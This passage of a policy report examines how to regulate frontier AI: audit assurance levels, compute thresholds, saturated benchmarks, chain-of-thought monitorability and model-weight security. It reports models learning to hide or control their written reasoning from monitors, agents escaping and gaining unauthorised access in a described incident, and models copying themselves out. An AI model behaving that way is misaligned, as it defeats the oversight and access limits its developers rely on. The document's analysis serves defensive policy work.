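| The safeguard exists | Documents, settings, a short interview | Days | Whether it meets the rule's definition |
| It operates | Logs, decision records, staff interviews | Weeks or months | How much to sample, and how many lapses are too many |
| It works | The system with the safeguard on and off, plus computing power | Months of specialists' time | How hard to attack, and how much risk is acceptable |

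Sampling lets an auditor check whether a control is working without reading every record. If a control lapses 5% of the time, an auditor who inspects 60 randomly chosen records has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one lapse. A sample that size is good enough to catch carelessness but nearly useless for catching a single deliberate act. If one record in 10,000 shows someone bypassing the control, the sample has a 0.6% chance of including it. A thief who copied a model's weights onto a memory stick might leave no record.

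Lawmakers could measure checkability directly by giving two auditors the same evidence and comparing their verdicts. The simple rate of agreement is misleading, though, especially when nearly every control passes, because the auditors would often agree by chance. Suppose two auditors each pass 90 of the same 100 controls and give the same verdict on 90 of them. If each had passed 90% of controls at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the auditors achieved. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

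Auditors are likely to disagree most about quality. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes grading companies' safety frameworks from A to F on seven criteria. Some concern whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, and others whether the company will follow it. The paper warns that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, so scores may be inconsistent, and that few people could grade credibly. A rule that a framework must be "adequate" would have the same problem, and fines would depend on these judgments.

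### What an AI auditor can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for auditing frontier developers. Its 48 authors include Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, who took opposite sides in the dispute about evidence, though being listed as an author did not mean endorsing every claim. Several other authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits.

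Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much an auditor must take on trust. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
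| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the system's internals, logs, interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything, including authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

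These levels do not correspond exactly to the three kinds of verification. Even an AAL-1 auditor attacks the model a little, which gives some evidence of whether its safeguards work, but mostly accepts the company's word about how they run from day to day. An AAL-2 auditor could confirm that the company followed its own release procedure for a particular model, which is a finding about operation. Some doubts about effect would remain even at AAL-3, because the auditor would know no more than the industry does about weaknesses in the best available methods for making models behave as intended.

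In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 with investment in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues counted that review as one of the first AAL-1 audits. Most outside evaluators had no more access than a paying customer. They assessed systems at a single point in time, under confidential contracts, and companies often updated a system without letting them look again.

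Frontier AI auditors therefore still usually get fairly shallow access. If they need AAL-3 access to judge compliance with a rule, they cannot check it yet, however precise its wording.

An accurate audit can still miss a company's riskiest system, because companies run many versions of a model, including internal ones with fewer restrictions, and the auditor may examine only the flagship product. An audit can also become outdated within a week if the company loosens a filter or connects a new tool. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that certificates state the conditions they depend on and lapse when those conditions change, though they concede that there is no consensus yet on how big a change should count. A legislature can at least specify which systems an audit must cover and require companies to tell the auditor about changes.

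### A weak control that everyone follows

A control that auditors can check easily may not protect much. As a rough guide, the protection a rule provides is the share of attacks the control stops multiplied by the rate of compliance. Suppose a simple control stops 20% of attacks, and companies comply 95% of the time because auditors can easily catch violations. Requiring it would prevent 19% of attacks. Suppose a stronger control stops 80% of attacks but is hard to audit, so companies comply only 40% of the time. Requiring it would prevent 32%. Compliance with the stronger control would have to fall below about 24% (19 divided by 80) before the simple control did better.

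By the same calculation, raising compliance by ten percentage points adds two points of protection for the simple control and eight for the better one. Money for auditing may therefore be better spent on research that makes a strong safeguard easier to audit than on perfect enforcement of a weak one.

However, the regulator does not know that the true compliance rate is 40%. If auditors report 90%, the regulator will think the better control prevents 72% of attacks when it actually prevents 32%, and may relax other precautions. With the simple control, the regulator knows how little protection it is getting.

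Companies may also need the same staff for both controls. Suppose they voluntarily use the better control 40% of the time, and the law then requires the simple one. If the controls catch attacks independently, protection rises from 32% to about 45%. But if the new paperwork takes security engineers away from the better control and its use falls to 10%, protection drops to about 25%, below the 32% without the rule. The rule lowers protection overall once use of the better control falls below roughly 20%.

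Attackers may also choose their targets. The calculation assumes that they attack complying and non-complying companies equally often, which is reasonable if every company sometimes fails to comply. But if 40% of companies comply fully and the rest not at all, a thief who can tell them apart will target those that don't comply. In that case neither control helps much until almost every company complies, which is a reason to prefer the control that auditors can check.

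### Do inspections make anyone safer?

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random, which gave researchers an unusual chance to test whether checking compliance reduces harm. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar ones and found that inspections cut injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. Levine (2012), who presented the study to Congress under the same title, reported evidence that the drop lasted at least five years. The study measured injuries by workers' compensation claims because inspectors often make firms keep fuller injury logs, which can make injuries appear to rise.

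The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales, though the sales estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 8%. Levine compared the analysis to that of a clinical trial. The US Department of Labor reviewed the article and rated its causal evidence only "moderate". The researchers did not know which firms Cal/OSHA had drawn its random selection from, so they had to choose the comparison firms themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion over whether to visit a selected firm.

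The result is still encouraging for checkable rules. Levine reasons that if the rules Cal/OSHA enforced had been costly and useless, inspections would not have reduced injuries and would have hurt firms' growth. But the study averages over all the enforced rules, so it cannot show which ones reduced injuries. It also covers only single-site firms and does not measure how much the threat of inspection changed behaviour elsewhere.

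Levine also warned Congress against a simpler kind of evidence. Members of the federal Voluntary Protection Programs, which recognise employers with good safety records, have far fewer injuries than their industry average. But employers must have a below-average injury rate to join and remain members, so the comparison does not show that the programmes prevent injuries.

Research on whether security certificates prevent data breaches can have a similar problem, because careful companies are probably more likely to seek a certificate. Certified companies might therefore suffer fewer breaches even if the checklist behind the certificate prevented none. A regulator could learn more by picking some companies at random for an early audit and comparing them with those audited later. There are too few frontier AI developers for such a trial, so it would have to use ordinary companies that follow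 the same security standards.

### Who pays the auditor?

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required industrial plants that are likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. The system had several of the protections that people now propose for AI auditing. Audit teams needed a certificate, renewed every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. However, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type.

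*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement with the state regulator. The researchers randomly selected about half of 473 plants for the new system, assigned auditors to them at random, and paid those auditors a flat fee from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid accurate auditors more.

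Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles from boiler chimneys. When the engineers took their own measurements, 59% were over it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut false reports by about 80%, and the improvement held when the researchers compared the same auditors under both systems. Plants in the new system then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

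A numerical limit on chimney readings is about as easy to check as a requirement can be. Even so, the auditors under the old system would mostly have agreed with one another and been wrong. Agreement between auditors is therefore weak evidence when they all depend on the companies they audit.

Duflo and colleagues cannot say which part of their package mattered most, and they caution that the results may not apply to other sectors. They argue that the parts support one another. For example, a higher fee without repeat measurements might have paid auditors more for the same false reports.

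Repeating an AI audit would be harder because a second team would need the same confidential access. If the cost rose in proportion to the share repeated, repeating a fifth of a $1 million AAL-2 audit would add $200,000. Random selection would also work badly in such a small industry, because with six developers and one audit each a year, picking one audit in five would test about one developer annually. Having the regulator repeat part of every audit would make more sense.

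### The supply of auditors

Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor from January 2028. A similar arrangement failed in Gujarat, although American auditors may have more to fear from lawsuits and lost reputation. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an auditor whose fee does not depend on the result may go easy on a client, because a harsh audit could lose it future work. They wanted to see progress by the end of 2026 toward other ways of paying auditors.

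The small number of developers also makes ordinary independence rules difficult to apply. In other fields, a common warning sign is a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor that earned all its fees equally from six frontier developers would get about 17% from each. To stay under 10%, it would need more than ten equally large clients, including some outside frontier AI. Many people who understand these systems also own shares in the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclosed their shares.

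Anthropic admitted in June 2026 that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist", but still proposed requiring developers to engage an outside evaluator within six months of a federal law. To stop companies from shopping for lenient evaluators, it suggested that government agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. It also suggested paying evaluators from a pooled fund. These proposals closely resemble the Gujarat reforms, and Anthropic supports them even though it would face such audits itself. But the six-month deadline could arrive before there are enough good evaluators to assign.

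It is also hard to decide what to audit companies against. Because Illinois lets developers write most of their own frameworks, a company that promises little can pass its audit easily, while one that promises more risks failing. Brundage and colleagues point out that existing laws contain few substantive standards and that no accepted set of audit criteria for frontier AI is detailed enough. Auditors can hold companies to their frameworks, but someone else has to decide whether those frameworks are good enough.

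### Box-ticking

Regulators need checkable rules because they can only punish what they can prove. This is the best reply to the common worry, shared by Brundage and colleagues, that such rules lead companies to satisfy the inspector and neglect the danger. In the year before the experiment in Gujarat, the regulator had cut off the water or power of about one plant in ten, and it reserved its harshest penalties for plants with readings far above the limit. With accurate audits, it could identify those plants, which probably explains why the dirtiest ones cut their pollution most. If the law had only required plants to pollute "responsibly", each penalty would have led to an argument about what that word meant.

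Anthropic's proposal makes a similar distinction. It would let an agency seek fines, rising with a company's revenue, for failing to run required evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents. A court could establish any of these failures from documents. The proposal is much more cautious about penalties that depend on judging a model too dangerous. One safeguard against overreach would limit the agency to acting on listed violations, such as an outside evaluator's finding of significant risk, not its own assessment of the danger.

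Companies still have an incentive to game looser rules. Brundage and colleagues warn that overly flexible standards encourage companies to shop for the auditor with the most convenient opinion. A company that might have met a precise standard with a misleading checklist can pay for a favourable judgement under a vague one.

The box-ticking criticism is strongest when a law requires only that a safeguard exist. Lawmakers can partly answer it by fixing the conditions of a test but not the methods of attack. In penetration testing, a company hires specialists to break into its own systems through any weakness they can find. A rule could require a developer to give an accredited team eight weeks with the model, with its safeguards on and off, and to send the team's unedited report to the regulator. An inspector could check the dates, the access and the report. The company could not prepare for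 a fixed list of tests, because the team would choose its own methods, including ones that nobody had thought of when the rule was written.

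## Will the rule still fit the next generation of models?

A rule can meet the first four criteria and still fail the fifth, stability, if developers replace the models its drafters had in mind.

Some rules depend on how developers train models. Schuett and colleagues mention a requirement to fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training steers it toward the kind they prefer. A developer that discovered a safer method would still have to use the old one. Other rules depend on how a model reasons or how people use it. A duty that begins at public release makes sense if a model can do little harm before customers have it. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), company policy required safeguards for this model even when only employees used it, because of its hacking skills and ability to act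 autonomously. Still others depend on a number that lawmakers chose with existing models in mind.

### Six doublings in two years

METR publishes the best-known measure of how fast models change. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task usually takes a person. METR found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that METR's November update put the doubling time at 3.6 months and that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

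If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) in *T* months. At four months per doubling, it would double six times during a two-year rulemaking, growing by a factor of 64.

| Time taken to write the rule | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 1 year | 10 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 2 years | 102 | 64 | 11 |
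| 3 years | 1,024 | 512 | 35 |

The amount of work AI models can do is doubling about every four months, so it would less than double within the Kill Switch bill's 90-day deadline. The EPA took about a year to issue its first emission standards, which would now be long enough for three doublings. If models can do a week's work when a two-year rulemaking starts, they could do 64 weeks' work when it ends.

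Estimates of AI progress change too quickly for anyone to plan around an exact figure. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, and two newer models then beat both trends. Over two years, the first estimate implies an 8-fold increase and the second a 34-fold increase, so an official's two-year forecast would have quadrupled in three months. Growth could also speed up further. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

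The horizon also leaves out a lot, because the original tasks were mostly in software and research. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve seeing and using a computer screen, and that one leading model's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Models also do worse when nobody can check the answer automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff found none of them useful.

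The technology writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that the METR chart measures performance on benchmarks and badly overstates what models can do in real work. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of research tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart predicted. If he is right, a drafter has more time than the table suggests, at least for rules about what models can do for employers. This applies less to rules about attacks, because attackers can try again after a failure. A model that succeeds half the time has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts.

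The factor of 64 describes the length of tasks. It does not measure danger or how quickly a safeguard weakens. A lock on a server room, for example, does not become 64 times weaker. The calculation is a reason to look closely at any part of a rule that assumes something about the model.

### Thresholds for computing power

Lawmakers chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because developers can estimate it in advance and officials can check it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which no model had reached at the time. The federal government has since revoked the order, but Illinois uses the same number.

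A fixed training-compute threshold can become outdated in two ways. Ordinary models cross it as developers spend more on training, and dangerous models can fall below it as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 8 × 10²⁶ operations today and better methods halve that every year. In three years, a developer could reach it with 10²⁶ operations, and the Illinois definition would no longer cover that model. Officials could only raise the FRONTIER Act's threshold, so they could exempt ordinary models but not extend the law to dangerous models trained with less compute.

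A separate problem is that models can now improve their answers at run time, when people use them, by reasoning at length or by producing many answers and picking the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that does more computing at run time. These figures are illustrative, but a hundredfold gap would put the second model well below even the EU's threshold. None of the thresholds Ansari compared counts run-time computing.

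Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers (distillation) or train an existing model a little further. Further training typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in the original run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Illinois counts further training toward the total, but adding less than 1% will rarely push a model over the threshold, even if it makes the model much more capable.

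Most of the 2026 proposals for American law keep a computing threshold and add a test of the company's revenue or spending. A spending test should stay useful for longer, because a threshold of $1 billion a year in research will identify a large laboratory whatever kind of model it trains. But it measures the developer, not the model, so it would miss a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. That would track the danger more closely, but developers would no longer know in advance whether the law applied to them, as they do with a computing threshold, and officials would need a capability test that stayed reliable.

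Run-time computing could also count toward the threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes an admittedly imperfect measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and run-time computing. It would capture models that depend on long reasoning. But users partly decide how much computing to spend on each question, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

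Proposals for international agreements differ widely on the training compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, of which four specify thresholds. The level above which those four would ban training ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a factor of 1,000. Ansari seems right that training compute is a useful first filter but not enough to govern what happens after training. A rule can use it to decide which companies must register or talk to the regulator, but it is a poor basis for deciding which models are safe.

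### Tests that models outgrow

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, can age even faster. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well AI systems learn to solve unfamiliar puzzles. The best score at the time was about half a percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with test software tailored to OpenAI's models and 62.7% with a neutral version, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A law requiring extra protections for any model that scored above 80% would have covered no models in March, and by September, whether it covered GPT-6 Astra would have depended on which software the tester used.

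Safety tests have the same problem. OpenAI stopped using two of its tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, because recent models got nearly perfect scores. Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts on a related test of whether users can override a developer's instructions, so that test may reveal little about Astra's successor. If a rule had named any of these tests, models would have scored very well every year, and no one would have learned whether the danger had gone or the attacks had become too easy.

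Tests can also be unfair to older models. OpenAI has a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules. They came from attacker models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says this is why the earlier models score worse. To check whether Astra's improvement was real, the company took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in Astra's training. If a rule fixed the set of prompts, that check would stop working once developers trained on them.

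METR's own measure has had similar trouble. To estimate a horizon, METR fits a curve relating a model's success rate to the time people need for each task, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. If the model succeeds at nearly everything, the crossing point lies beyond most of the tasks, so few of them help locate it. In January 2026, only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer, according to METR (2026). As of September, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. AISI's longest cyber task was 12 hours, and AISI had to limit how much text models could process because their success rates were otherwise too high to calculate a horizon.

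METR has since added much longer tasks, but the full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Part of the difficulty is unavoidable, because timing one expert on a 64-week task takes 64 weeks, during which the horizon might double three or four times. To keep a test useful, a legislature could require developers to show that a strong existing model does not already get nearly full marks on it. An official could check that from two scores, and the requirement would still make sense after the test changed.

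### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or another model can check it for signs of misconduct. Monitorability is how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its reasoning, its actions and other evidence. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended investing in chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other protections, but warned that it might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

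In March 2026, monitoring models' written reasoning looked fairly robust. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, OpenAI used more than 13,000 tasks to test whether models could change their reasoning when told to. On medium-length reasoning, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

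In these tests, OpenAI had mostly instructed Astra to evade the monitors, and in other tests Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol did. So the decline shows that a monitor would be less reliable if a model tried to hide something, not that Astra usually tries to.

This trend is unlikely to reverse without deliberate effort, because its causes are things developers do to improve their models. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers found that models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could reason more without writing anything down. Some changes of architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could make a model better at controlling what it wrote. The researchers call their measures imperfect, but they expect monitoring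 to become harder as models grow more intelligent. AISI found a similar trend in its own testing before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Reading the reasoning can even make a monitor worse. In a simulation described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a newer OpenAI model missed 19% of Astra's violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't explained the cause or said how many cases the comparison covered, and other tests have found the reasoning helpful, so this result shouldn't count for too much. Still, it is a reason not to require developers to use the reasoning before anyone knows when it helps.

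If a legislature had passed a law in March requiring developers to monitor models' reasoning, companies would now have to maintain a weaker safeguard, and some might rely on it too much. A rule requiring developers to detect unauthorised actions and alert someone who could stop them would have lasted longer. OpenAI could have complied in March mainly by reading the reasoning, and later by changing its methods. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a newer system that starts with probes of a model's internal activity, then has other models review its reasoning and actions. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through this system, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach.

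Some people would rather use the law to stop this change than adapt to it. Astra uses looped transformers, an architecture that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more of its work before writing anything. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI capabilities must not advance at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI systems.

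The chance that a safeguard won't fit future models is a reason not to require it only if lawmakers are willing to let models change in ways that break it. Building codes, for example, require fire exits, and architects have to design around them. However, a duty to keep models monitorable could rule out more efficient designs, and nobody yet has a measure of monitorability good enough to set a pass mark. For now, lawmakers could require developers to show that they can still oversee each new model, without prescribing the method.

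### Rules that never mention the model

Rules on record-keeping, incident reporting and physical security seem much less likely to become outdated in this way. A duty to keep logs for five years or to guard a data centre doesn't depend on how a model reasons or how much computing it took to train, though these rules do rest on assumptions about people.

Suppose a rule says that two employees must approve any copying of a model's weights. If one of them lets an AI agent use his credentials, the agent could request the copy and he could approve it, and the log would look as if two careful people had been involved. Physical security cannot stop an agent that already runs on the company's servers. O'Keefe and Winter note that the agents in the Hugging Face incident also gained unauthorised access to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now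 trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the sealed environment. Anthropic's proposal would require security against "insider threats" without defining an insider. The word usually means an employee or contractor, so a definition should state whether it includes software.

Reporting duties can become less effective even if their wording stays accurate. A company can report only what it notices, and it will notice less if models become harder to monitor. Reports would then fall even if incidents rose. O'Keefe and Winter mention that OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a software service, in May 2026, and that independent researchers discovered it only recently. Fixed reporting intervals can also become outdated. Anthropic proposes risk reports every six months but accepts that they may need to be more frequent if progress accelerates.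 With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would already grow almost threefold between reports.

Record-keeping requirements have a similar weakness if they name the wrong records. Astra wrote no reasoning in some of the simulated attacks, so a requirement to keep a model's written reasoning would have preserved nothing from them. A record of every action the system took, and whose credentials it used, would have shown what happened in those attacks. These rules are still much more durable than a computing threshold, because changing "employee" to "person or automated system" is far easier than finding a new measure of danger.

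### Which words would become false?

A drafter can test a clause by underlining every word that describes a model, how people train or use it, or who controls it, and asking which of those words would become false, meaningless or trivially easy to satisfy if the next model differed. The table applies this test to some typical wording.

| Wording in a draft | What would make it fail | More durable wording |
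|---|---|---|
| "Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations" | Developers reach the same capability with less training | The same number as a first filter, with a spending test beside it |
| "Must score below 20% on test X" | Every new model scores above 20%, dangerous or not | "Must test for the danger using a test that strong existing models do not already saturate" |
| "Must review the model's written reasoning" | The model reasons without writing, or controls what it writes | "Must detect unauthorised actions and alert a person who can stop them" |
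| "Employees with access to the weights" | AI agents hold the credentials | "Any person or automated system with access" |
| "Before public release" | The model can cause harm while only its developer uses it | "Before use inside or outside the company" |

A drafter should make the last two changes, which have almost no downside because an auditor can check the new wording as easily as the old. Replacing a named method with a goal is harder to justify, because two auditors may disagree about whether a monitor is good enough. Whether to do it depends on how soon the method is likely to fail. If the method would probably last ten years, naming it may be worthwhile for the certainty. If the rule must include a number, an agency required to review it every year can keep it current more easily than a legislature can.

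Comparisons with earlier models can also help. Anthropic would require a developer to publish a new safety report when it releases a model that is materially more capable, in one of the listed areas of risk, than any it has released before. That baseline updates automatically, but it would be a poor test of whether a model is safe enough because, as with comparisons to rivals' models, risk could rise steadily in small steps.

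The test requires drafters to imagine how the next model might differ, and they will sometimes get this wrong. They can reduce the problem by applying the test to existing models, asking whether the clause would have made sense for the chatbots of 2023, the first models that reasoned at length, and agents that work unsupervised for a week. A clause that would already have failed once since 2023 probably does not belong in a statute.

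## Is weight security ready to be a fixed rule?

Weight security looks like the easiest of the four safeguards to write into law because rules about logins, locked rooms and access logs depend less on how a model works than most AI rules do. Some parts of it are easy, but others depend on chips that manufacturers have not yet designed.

A model's weights are a very large file, and whoever copies it gets the result of the training run. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), so a thief could have generated a million words for under $7. The thief would also need suitable computers and the model's architecture, which RAND thinks he or she might infer from the weights.

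The developer's other protections do not work on stolen weights. Usage monitoring and account bans run on the developer's servers, and a thief can train the stolen model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. A company can reset passwords after a leak, but it cannot recall or disable a stolen model.

When RAND wrote, it knew of one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model had leaked permanently. It cites a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Neither leak seems to have involved a break-in. Meta had shared its model with approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer. There may also have been undisclosed thefts. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew about had never become public, so the absence of public incidents is even weaker evidence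 for this safeguard than for others.

Even perfect weight security would only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. Rivals can train their own models on a model's answers, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of the techniques behind a model. If an equally dangerous model will be free to download in a year, protecting the weights delays the harm by a year. The delay is worth having if people use it to patch software or prepare for outbreaks, but because the benefit is temporary, it justifies only a limited cost.

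### RAND's five levels

For the 2024 report, Sella Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories, including guessing passwords, bribing staff, compromising a supplier and breaking in with guns. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them on real targets.

Experts then scored how feasible each route was for five kinds of attacker. The scores are rough averages of their opinions. The team placed each defence at the lowest level where the attack it stops becomes feasible, then adjusted the results after further consultation. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

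| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Hardware security keys, weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, interfaces that resist copying, two independent layers of defence |
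| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Encryption during use, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, eight independent layers |

Level 2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. Strength in one category also cannot make up for weakness in another, so a company with excellent encryption is still exposed if someone left a second copy of the weights on an ordinary server.

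RAND urged frontier developers to adopt eight measures at once:

- a security plan focused on weight theft
- central storage for all copies
- fewer people with access
- interfaces that resist copying
- an insider threat programme
- several layers of defence
- realistic attacks by outside specialists
- encryption during use

It thought most of them were feasible within about a year, and that frontier developers had not yet fully adopted them.

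### What has changed since 2024

Developers now promise more. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 12 companies had published such policies by December 2025, and all but the South Korean company Naver included weight security. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing. They included two-person approval for access to the weights and preliminary limits on outgoing data. In 2026, RAND wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" practices close to its lower security levels. RAND's wording is cautious, and a company's policy is only evidence of what it intends to do.

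The highest security level, previously only sketched, now also has a draft standard. In 2024, RAND said that level 5 was not yet achievable. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and government security specialists, has since published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and several years to work. The goal is for companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

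Their design keeps the weights in an enclave inside a network with no outside connections. Only tested and cryptographically signed code can run there, hardware limits how much data can leave, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. The controls are written as additions to a US government catalogue, NIST SP 800-53, so auditors who use it would recognise the format. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare.

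Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but they leave specific defences against it to a later version. That version is urgently needed, because the agents in the Hugging Face incident also got into OpenAI's own systems.

### Six parts, five criteria

"Weight security" is too broad to pass or fail as a whole. The table judges six of its parts separately.

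| Part | Expert agreement | Evidence | Cost if the rule is wrong | Checkability | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor login | Strong | Strong, from ordinary accounts | Small | High | High, if it covers software agents |
| Few, central copies | Strong on the aim, none on a number | Mostly engineering argument | Small for a register, larger for a cap | High for listed copies, low for hidden ones | Fairly high |
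| Limits on insiders | Strong on the danger, split on how many people | Indirect | Moderate | High for approvals and logs, low for vetting | High, if it covers software agents |
| Encryption during use | Strong on the direction | Limited, with known gaps | Large if chips are not ready | Moderate | Low while the hardware is changing |
| Limits on outgoing data | Split | Engineering argument | Small for internal models, possibly large for public ones | High | Moderate, since models may shrink |
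| Penetration testing | Strong | Good at finding weaknesses, poor at proving their absence | Small | High that it happened, low on its quality | High |

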